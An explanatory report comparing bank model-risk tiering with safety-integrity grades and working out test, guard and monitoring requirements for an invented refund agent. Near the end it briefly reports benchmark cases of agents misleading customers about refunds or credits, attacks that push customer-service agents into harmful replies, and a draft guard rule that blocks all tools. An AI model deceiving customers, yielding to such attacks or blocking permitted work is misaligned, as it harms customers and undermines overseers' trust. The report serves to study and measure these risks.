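Proponents of measurement argue that agents are easy enough to test that developers need not rely on the unproven assumption that careful work makes failures rare. This is true for modest targets. A company could run an unchanged agent on 3,000 different requests from its recent logs and check the outcomes with code. If it found no failures, it could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher for those users and that version, which a record of reviews and approvals cannot do.

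The argument weakens quickly beyond this point because developers run short of distinct, representative tasks with reliable answers, not because agents are too systematic to measure. The model may also change before developers have enough tasks. A perfect score on the 507 business tasks used to test Claude Opus 5 would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 170. A busy agent with a target in failures per hour would need hundreds of millions of different tasks, which developers couldn't collect even if they could afford the computing.

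A valid measurement also depends on version control, records of real use, and evaluators who did not build the agent. A company that measures its agents therefore still needs some of the practices required under the grades.

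## What bank model risk tiering shows

A large bank may run hundreds of models that estimate such things as the chance that a borrower will default. Banks have for years graded these models by importance, checked the important ones more thoroughly, and compared their estimates with actual outcomes. American regulators have given guidance on how to do this since 2011, so banking offers a test of graded rigor outside safety engineering.

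In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known by its Fed reference number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new text keeps most of the old principles but gives less detail, according to IBM Promontory's *Decoding the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management*.

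### Effective challenge and validation

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition was broader and did not require the method to be complex. A formula that predicts defaults from income and past payments is a model under both definitions. The new definition excludes a spreadsheet that adds up the bank's loans, as well as software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

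Both versions rely on "effective challenge", which means that objective experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. These experts need enough knowledge to find flaws, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. For example, they must be able to delay a model's launch if they discover a serious error.

Validation has three parts. Suppose a bank has a model that estimates how many mortgage borrowers will default. To assess its *conceptual soundness*, validators examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. They might object that the data come only from years when house prices rose. In *outcomes analysis*, they compare predicted defaults with actual ones. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's customers, its products or the market change.

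Conceptual soundness is the part of validation closest to the understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby want for critical systems. But SR 26-2 lets validators use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models where these are more practical than evaluating the theory behind a model. It therefore makes some allowance for models that nobody can fully explain, and relies more on their results.

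### How a bank sets a tier

Under SR 26-2, exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, or how much it matters to the bank. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, which the bank can often measure in dollars. (In ISO 26262, "exposure" means how often a car is in a dangerous situation.) Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks usually counts as riskier than one that does neither.

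The guidance treats a model's *inherent risk* separately from its materiality. Inherent risk increases with the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and problems in its data. A bank then considers the two together. The AI-SIL proposal similarly starts from the harm a failure could do and adds the difficulty of the AI's task.

SR 26-2 does not specify how many tiers banks should use or what work each tier requires. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority is more explicit about how banks should rate models. Since 2024, it has expected banks that calculate their capital with their own models to rate every model for materiality and complexity, and to have someone independent review the ratings. Like SR 26-2, it lets each bank decide what work each rating requires.

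An American bank might turn the guidance into three tiers. The following scheme is an illustration, and its review intervals are arbitrary:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Forecasts branch visits, to plan staffing | Selects customers for a credit card offer | Estimates losses on $20 billion of mortgages, to set capital |
| Testing before use | Comparison with recent data | Also data from a later period than the developers used | Also other assumptions and methods, and a review of data quality |
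| Validation | None, but the bank lists the model and watches how people use it | A qualified colleague reviews the design and results | Independent experts carry out all three parts |
| Performance review | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |

The low tier closely follows SR 26-2, under which a bank need only identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. If managers began to use the visit forecast to decide which branches to close, the model would need a higher tier even though its code was the same. The guidance recommends further analysis whenever a bank extends a model beyond its original use.

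SR 26-2 also advises banks to assess their models in aggregate, because models may share data, assumptions or methods. Ten low-tier models that all use the same faulty house price index could together cause a serious loss. Safety engineers would call the index a source of common-cause failure.

### Whether the tiers improved anything

There is little public evidence on whether the old guidance reduced errors or losses. Banks rarely publish what their validators find, and the law keeps examiners' reports confidential. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because the guidance reached the large national banks all at once. The regulators attribute the 2026 revision to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling, but they give no figures on the old guidance's effects.

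The best-known failure began in January 2012, nine months after regulators issued SR 11-7, when an investment office at JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for estimating how much it could lose in a day. The model roughly halved the office's reported risk. Over the following months, the office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The bank's investigators reported in 2013 that staff had run the model by copying data from one spreadsheet to another. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made price swings look half as large as they were.

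Any sensible scheme would have put this model in the highest tier, so tiering was not the problem. The bank also had a separate model review group, which approved this model after only limited back-testing (comparing a model's estimates with past results). The investigators found some evidence that pressure from the business had made the group hurry and overlook flaws. The bank had the independent review that a high tier calls for, but the reviewers did not provide effective challenge. A hospital that requires an outside team to approve an agent's prompt could have the same problem if the launch date has already been announced.

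One case from the first year of the guidance cannot show how well it worked over the next fourteen years. A bank with good records could learn more by comparing models just above and just below one of its own tier boundaries, since these would be similar in importance but would have received different amounts of checking.

IBM Promontory gives "industry friction" as one reason for replacing SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk. Small banks particularly objected to annual validation. The guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, which is easy to mistake for a full validation. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that it did not require annual validation. According to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, it also promised that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models if the bank's approach suited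 its risks.

Regulators have since moved bank supervision in general away from checking paperwork. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports new standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to withdraw such policies, out of concern that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

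Examiners who count missing documents may overlook a bad model with complete records. But documents are often an outsider's only way to discover a weakness before it causes a loss, and a bank that has not yet lost money on an agent may have little else to show an examiner.

### The exclusion of agents from SR 26-2

The 2026 guidance is voluntary. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may need it if they depend heavily on complex models or do business that community banks normally don't.

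A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still applies to other AI, such as a neural network that detects fraud. For anything the guidance does not cover, a bank's existing risk management should guide its choice of controls.

The exclusion divides systems that a bank would want to assess as a whole. Suppose an agent reads a loan application, calls a credit scoring model as one of its tools, and recommends a loan. Conventional software then blocks any loan above $50,000. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model. The footnote excludes the agent's language model, which is the least predictable part of the system, and the definition of a model excludes the fixed rule that is supposed to limit the agent's authority.

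The exclusion has reasons beyond novelty. *SR 26-2 lands*, a post on an AI vendor's website, points out that the guidance assumes a model produces an estimate, while an agent produces actions. Validators can ask whether an estimate was accurate, but for an action they need to know whether it was authorised, whether anyone can reverse it and how much damage it could do. An agent with open-ended functions is also hard to fit into guidance that begins with a clear statement of purpose.

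The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to work out by themselves how to treat agents. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less worried and argues that examiners already have some tools they can use. In April, the OCC announced that the three regulators planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents.

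### The OCC's framework for examiners

In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners, as Bulletin 2026-54. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore doesn't mean AI that surpasses people, and it covers even a simple chatbot that gives a branch's opening hours.

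Under the framework's basic principle, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. More serious uses may justify less autonomy, closer human oversight, more independent validation and better recovery arrangements. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how much of the decision passes to the AI) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less; in the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

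This is close to MIL-STD-882E's approach but departs from SR 26-2, in which complexity adds to a model's inherent risk. This departure makes sense for agents, since a dangerous agent and a harmless one may run on the same model.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists more detailed factors that a bank could consider before deployment and after a material change. Several can be applied to two agents at an imaginary bank:

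| Factor | Drafts internal credit memos | Sends wire transfers for business customers |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a wrong decision | An officer may be misled | Money goes to the wrong account |
| Reversibility | An officer can correct the draft | Often none once the recipient has moved the money |
| Autonomy | None, since an officer decides | Acts alone up to a set amount |
| Scope of permissions | Reads loan files | Moves money |
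| Sensitivity of data | High | High |
| Dependence on other systems | Loan records | Payment network, identity checks and fraud detection |

The table gives the wire transfer agent a higher grade than the memo agent. It also shows that the bank could reduce the risk by letting the wire transfer agent pay only accounts that the customer had used before, since fewer mistakes would then send money to a stranger. The memo agent's lower grade holds only if the officer really checks each draft.

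The OCC distinguishes two ways for people to supervise an agent. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it takes effect. A person "on the loop" watches the agent work and must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster, the choice between them may depend on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. Volume matters because nobody can watch 10,000 transfers an hour closely enough to stop a bad one, even with the authority to do so.

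The other advice covers many of the problems developers face when they test agents. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how often the system changes, how much the system's answers vary between runs and how far it depends on a supplier's model. The bank may monitor for rare events that could do serious harm as well as for average performance. For agents with more serious consequences or more autonomy, it may test whether it can detect a failure, suspend the agent and keep working without it. This advice includes no numbers, such as how many test tasks a high-risk agent should pass.

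The framework also contains a method for assigning risk tiers and a set of tier definitions, which the OCC calls illustrative. Examiners may use them, but banks do not have to adopt them. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against any part of the document, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The document may still influence banks in practice, because they typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not legally binding, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

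SR 26-2 advises banks to consider the combined risk of all their models, but the OCC states that its AI framework implies no requirement to aggregate AI risk. That omission could matter if, for example, a bank has 200 low-risk agents that all run on one supplier's model, because a faulty upgrade could disrupt them all at once. The framework does mention dependence on other systems, so an examiner could still raise the problem, but a bank that grades its agents one at a time might not notice it.

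State regulators had moved first. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group published a playbook in September 2026 containing questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of which are far smaller than the banks SR 26-2 is aimed at. *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) says the effort extends to financial technology companies as well as banks.

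According to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also wants regulators to treat low-risk uses of AI more lightly. Regulators thus broadly agree that scrutiny should depend on risk, but they have not agreed on what a bank must do for a high-risk agent.

### How bank tiers differ from SIL, ASIL and DAL

| | SIL, ASIL and DAL | US bank guidance |
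|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Mainly death and injury | Mainly the bank's financial losses; the OCC's AI framework adds effects on customers |
| Who sets the grade | Safety engineers, by the standard's criteria | The bank, by criteria it chooses |
| Work at each grade | Listed techniques or objectives | Whatever the bank considers proportionate |
| Independence | A separate person or organisation, depending on the grade | Enough to be objective, together with expertise and influence |
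| Use before the checks are complete | Not in normal service | Possible in urgent cases, with limits or closer monitoring |

A model's grade can depend on whose harm is counted. SR 26-2 defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so a model that wrongly rejects 200 mortgage applicants may be immaterial to a bank with $500 billion in assets, even though the rejections matter to the applicants. A hospital that copied bank tiering without changing this definition might grade an agent by the cost of a lawsuit instead of the harm to a patient.

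Each bank chooses its own criteria, so its tiers mean little to outsiders. A model rated "high" at one bank may be rated "medium" at another, and the business unit that wants a model usually benefits from a lower tier because it can launch sooner. In contrast, "catastrophic" has the same definition for every airliner manufacturer, and a certification authority can challenge a classification that looks too low. Bank tiers therefore can't give buyers of AI agents the common vocabulary that a certified SIL gives buyers of industrial controllers.

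The bank guidance doesn't prescribe specific work, and it is harder to judge whether it should. An auditor can check a developer's work against DO-178C's objectives but has no such list for a bank. But no one yet knows which techniques make a language model's dangerous failures rarer, so a fixed list might make banks spend money on the wrong ones. ISO/PAS 8800 has no fixed list of techniques for cars either, but it calls for an assurance argument from each project, and the bank guidance has no equivalent.

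The banks' standard of effective challenge requires reviewers to have expertise and influence as well as independence. An independent checker under DO-178C may still be too inexperienced to see a problem or too junior to be heard. The JPMorgan case shows how hard it is to secure influence by writing it into guidance.

The greatest advantage banks have is that many of their models make predictions that soon prove right or wrong. In one case, regulators have turned this into a formal scheme. Under rules published in 1996 by the Basel Committee, which coordinates bank regulation between countries, a bank estimates every day a trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. It then counts how often its losses exceeded the estimate over 250 trading days:

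| Days above the estimate | Zone | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | None |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | The bank normally holds more capital, increasing with the count |
| 10 or more | Red | The largest increase, and normally an investigation of the model |

Here the consequences depend on how the model performed, regardless of how carefully its developers worked. SIL, ASIL and DAL have no comparable rule for software. But if days are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, and a model that underestimates the risk, so that losses exceed its estimate on one day in 50, has a 44% chance of staying there. A year of daily results therefore cannot reliably distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 50, and an agent's dangerous failures should be far rarer than either.

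Lending models take longer to check because borrowers may default years after the bank approves them. The bank also doesn't learn which rejected applicants would have repaid, so a model could be too strict for years without the bank detecting the error from loan outcomes.

Some of an agent's errors are easier to detect than others. A bank can compare every transfer an agent made with the customer's authorisation the same night and count the errors. But if the agent gave a customer a misleading explanation of a loan, the bank may never find out, because the customer may not complain and may repay the loan on time.

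## A refund agent worked through the four approaches

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle 2,000 customer requests a day. The agent can read orders, message customers, issue refunds of up to $200 and close accounts. A wrong refund is one that the shop's policy does not allow. The shop wants to claim that the agent issues wrong refunds on fewer than one in 100,000 requests, or less than one every 50 days.

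### Grading the four tools

The illustrative tiers for agents run from inconvenience (Tier 1) to death (Tier 4). None of these tools could plausibly kill anyone, but as first built, all four reach Tier 3, serious harm that nobody can undo:

| Tool | Worst plausible result | Limit in code | Tier with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | The agent passes one customer's address to another | Open only the verified customer's records | 1 |
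| Message customers | A stranger receives private details | Write only to the customer in the conversation | 2 |
| Issue refunds | $400,000 lost in a day, if every request gets $200 | Pay at most $5,000 a day in total | 2 |
| Close accounts | Customers permanently lose store credit and purchase records | Suspend the account for 30 days before deleting anything | 2 |

IMDA, a Singapore government agency, similarly advises organisations to limit an agent's tool access at the planning stage. Hsu and colleagues class messages to outsiders as hard to reverse and payments as irreversible, so the shop should not treat messaging as harmless just because it moves no money. The grade can also depend on how the agent uses a tool. In *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), two calls to the same tool may belong to different tiers, for instance if one reads a single record and the other exports thousands.

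Without the limits, the shop would have to do the Tier 3 work. Compared with Tier 2, that mainly means linking every instruction in the prompt to a written requirement, having an independent reviewer check the tools' code, running 5,000 test tasks instead of 500, and keeping those tasks hidden from the prompt's author.

Each tool can have its own tier, but all four share one prompt and one model, so a single Tier 3 tool increases the work needed on the prompt and tests for the whole agent. If closing accounts were the only Tier 3 tool, the shop could avoid most of that extra work by having its staff close accounts.

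After the Tier 3 work, the shop can state who reviewed the agent, what they checked and which hidden tests it passed. Hidden tests can catch failures that the builder's own checks miss. In one run of *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems build other agents, a retail agent passed all ten of its builder's checks but failed two-fifths of the hidden tests.

The shop still can't state how often the agent pays wrong refunds. Testing 5,000 representative tasks without a wrong refund would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,700, which allows more than one wrong refund a day. The reviews and approvals may well make errors rarer, but nobody knows by how much.

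### Measuring the agent alone

Under the zero-failure formula, the agent must complete about 300,000 independent runs without a wrong refund to show with 95% confidence that it meets the shop's target. If each run takes a minute and costs ten cents, 1,000 copies of the agent would finish in five hours for $30,000. But preparing the requests and their correct outcomes would take one person about 80 years, at half an hour per request.

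Tests of this size are practical when a program can generate both the questions and the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) evaluated models a million times on simple maths problems made from templates. When a model made no errors, the result ruled out failure rates above about 1 in 190,000 with more than 95% confidence. A shop could generate refund requests the same way, but requests from a few templates would be too similar to count as independent.

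The shop could instead use live requests, recording the agent's proposals while staff make the real decisions. Collecting 300,000 requests would take 150 days, which may be too slow when a supplier withdraws a model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, enough to collect 120,000 requests and support a claim of 1 in 40,000 about the replacement. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic also publishes earliest retirement dates, and Claude Opus 5.5 will remain available until at least September 2027, so a shop that plans ahead can start collecting requests sooner.

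Even a good agent would probably fail the large test. An agent that pays a wrong refund once in 200,000 requests has half the target error rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without an error.

Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 100 requests takes far fewer runs, at 299. But that rate still allows up to 20 wrong refunds a day, and the test doesn't separate good agents from mediocre ones well. An agent that fails once in 1,000 requests, or twice a day, passes about 74% of the time, compared with 99.7% for one that meets the shop's target.

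Whether a current agent would pass the small test depends on its customers. In *XYEval* (2026), five 2026 models completed 80.7% to 89.5% of simulated retail tasks, but only 53.5% to 79.0% when the tasks included misleading suggestions. Most of those failures were probably not wrong refunds, but a shop that tests only with honest, well-informed customers will still underestimate its error rate.

### Putting a guard in front of the refund tool

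Suppose the agent passes the small test, so its rate of wrong refunds is below 0.01. The shop adds a guard, which checks each proposed refund against the order record before paying it. The probability that a request ends in a wrong refund is then

P(agent proposes it) × P(guard misses it, given that the agent proposed it)

If the guard misses one bad refund in 1,000, the bound is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is about one wrong refund every 50 days, which is the shop's target.

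*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes the kind of error a guard can stop. A simulated customer returned a tablet and asked for the $989.70 to be refunded to a Mastercard. The agent agreed and the customer confirmed, but the customer had paid with a gift card, and the policy allowed a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. Asking the customer to confirm didn't prevent the error because the customer had requested the wrong payment method. A guard can also prevent double payments. Sankar and colleagues built one that records an approved action before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a refund because the payment system was slow to respond.

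The formula's second factor must be the guard's miss rate on the bad refunds this agent actually proposes, so the formula doesn't assume that the agent and the guard fail independently. To show directly that the guard misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these refunds, the shop would need 2,995 of them, all blocked. If the agent proposes a bad refund once in every 100 requests, producing that many would take about 300,000 requests, as many as testing the agent alone. The guard reduces the testing needed only if the shop can test it on invented bad refunds, which may be easier to catch than real ones.

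*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with a simple example of two steps that each succeed with probability r. If one hidden factor decides both, they succeed together with probability r, instead of the r² that independence would give. For the shop, the hidden factor could be a courier's data feed that marks delivered parcels as lost. The agent proposes a refund because of the false record, and the guard approves it for the same reason. If such data make the guard miss 5% of bad refunds, the bound becomes one in 2,000 requests, or one a day, and improving the guard's code would not help.

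Two published figures suggest that 5% is not an extreme assumption. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to draft guard rules from a written policy, then automatically removed or repaired the defective ones. On simulated retail tasks, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, about 22% of the original rate. In a worked example for a nuclear plant's control system, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) attributes 4.5% of hardware failures and 42.9% of software failures to causes shared by redundant components. Those components were identical, while a guard is very different from a language model, so a smaller share of their failures should have a common cause.

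| Bad refunds the guard misses | Basis | Bound per request | Wrong refunds at 2,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Assumed | 1 in 100,000 | One every 50 days |
| 5% | Assumed, with shared bad data | 1 in 2,000 | 1 a day |
| 22% | Retail result from *NOMOS* | 1 in 450 | 4 or 5 a day |
| 43% | Software in the nuclear example | 1 in 230 | 8 or 9 a day |

### What none of these numbers covers

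Every figure so far counts only wrong refunds, but the agent can also do harm with its messages. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no tool can issue one. In another, the agent has instructions to tell customers that a refused refund is with the finance department, though nobody has sent it there. No money moves in either case, so a guard on the refund tool has nothing to check. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks aimed at producing a harmful reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations with the guard and 41.0% without it.

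The guard could also refuse refunds that customers are owed. One draft rule in *NOMOS* required the agent to verify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for verifying customers, so the agent could not have used any tool. The automatic checks caught this, but a shop that counted only wrong payments would have missed it, because the blocked agent would have made no payments.

The list of hazards may be incomplete. For example, if the agent can remember past cases, it may start to treat small refunds as the standard way to end a dispute, a risk that *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes. Each payment might satisfy every rule in the guard, but customers could still learn that complaining gets them money.

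An agent's memory also helps a customer who keeps trying to cheat. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a harmful four-step task in which the agent failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports a claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts. A fraudster may similarly get further with an agent that remembers what it accepted yesterday.

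Next month's model update would make the agent's test results obsolete. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, even the least disruptive upgrade broke 2.3% of judgements about search results. The same share of this shop's requests would be 46 a day, although refund decisions may be more or less sensitive to a new model. Going back to the old version can break more judgements than the upgrade did. The guard's code would stay the same, but a new model may make mistakes that the shop didn't test the guard against.

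### The strongest claim for the least work

The shop can reach its target with far fewer tests if it reduces the number of requests in which a wrong refund is possible. For example, conventional software could let the agent use the refund tool for at most 100 requests a day, and only when a verified customer has an order recent enough to return. Staff would handle any others. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same principle to ordinary programs. If a proof rules out failure for most inputs, only the rest need sampling.

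The target of one wrong refund every 50 days is 0.02 a day. If the agent proposes a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests that open the tool, the guard may miss up to one in 50:

100 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02 a day

Both limits have to hold at once, so the shop should test each at 97.5% confidence to have 95% confidence in the result. That takes 368 clean runs of the agent and 183 bad refunds that the guard blocks, about 550 tests instead of 300,000. Each of the 368 runs must use a different request that opens the refund tool, because errors are more likely in these requests than in questions about opening hours. Four days of logs would supply enough requests. One person spending half an hour on each could work out the right answers in about five weeks.

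Graded rigor determines where the remaining effort should go. The guard and the software that opens the refund tool need independent review and full decision coverage, because the calculation depends on them. Staff take over account closures, and code restricts whose records the agent can read and whom it can message, so the prompt needs only Tier 2 review. The shop can repeat all 550 tests when the model changes, well within 60 days' notice. The reliability claims in Hsu and colleagues' examples last one month, and the shop could repeat the tests that often too.

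Testing the guard on thousands more invented refunds would add little, because bad order data would probably become the main cause of misses. The shop would do better to compare its order records with those of the courier and the payment company every night, and to have someone check a sample of paid refunds. The claim rests on the assumption that the guard catches at least 98% of the bad refunds the agent actually proposes, including those based on false records.
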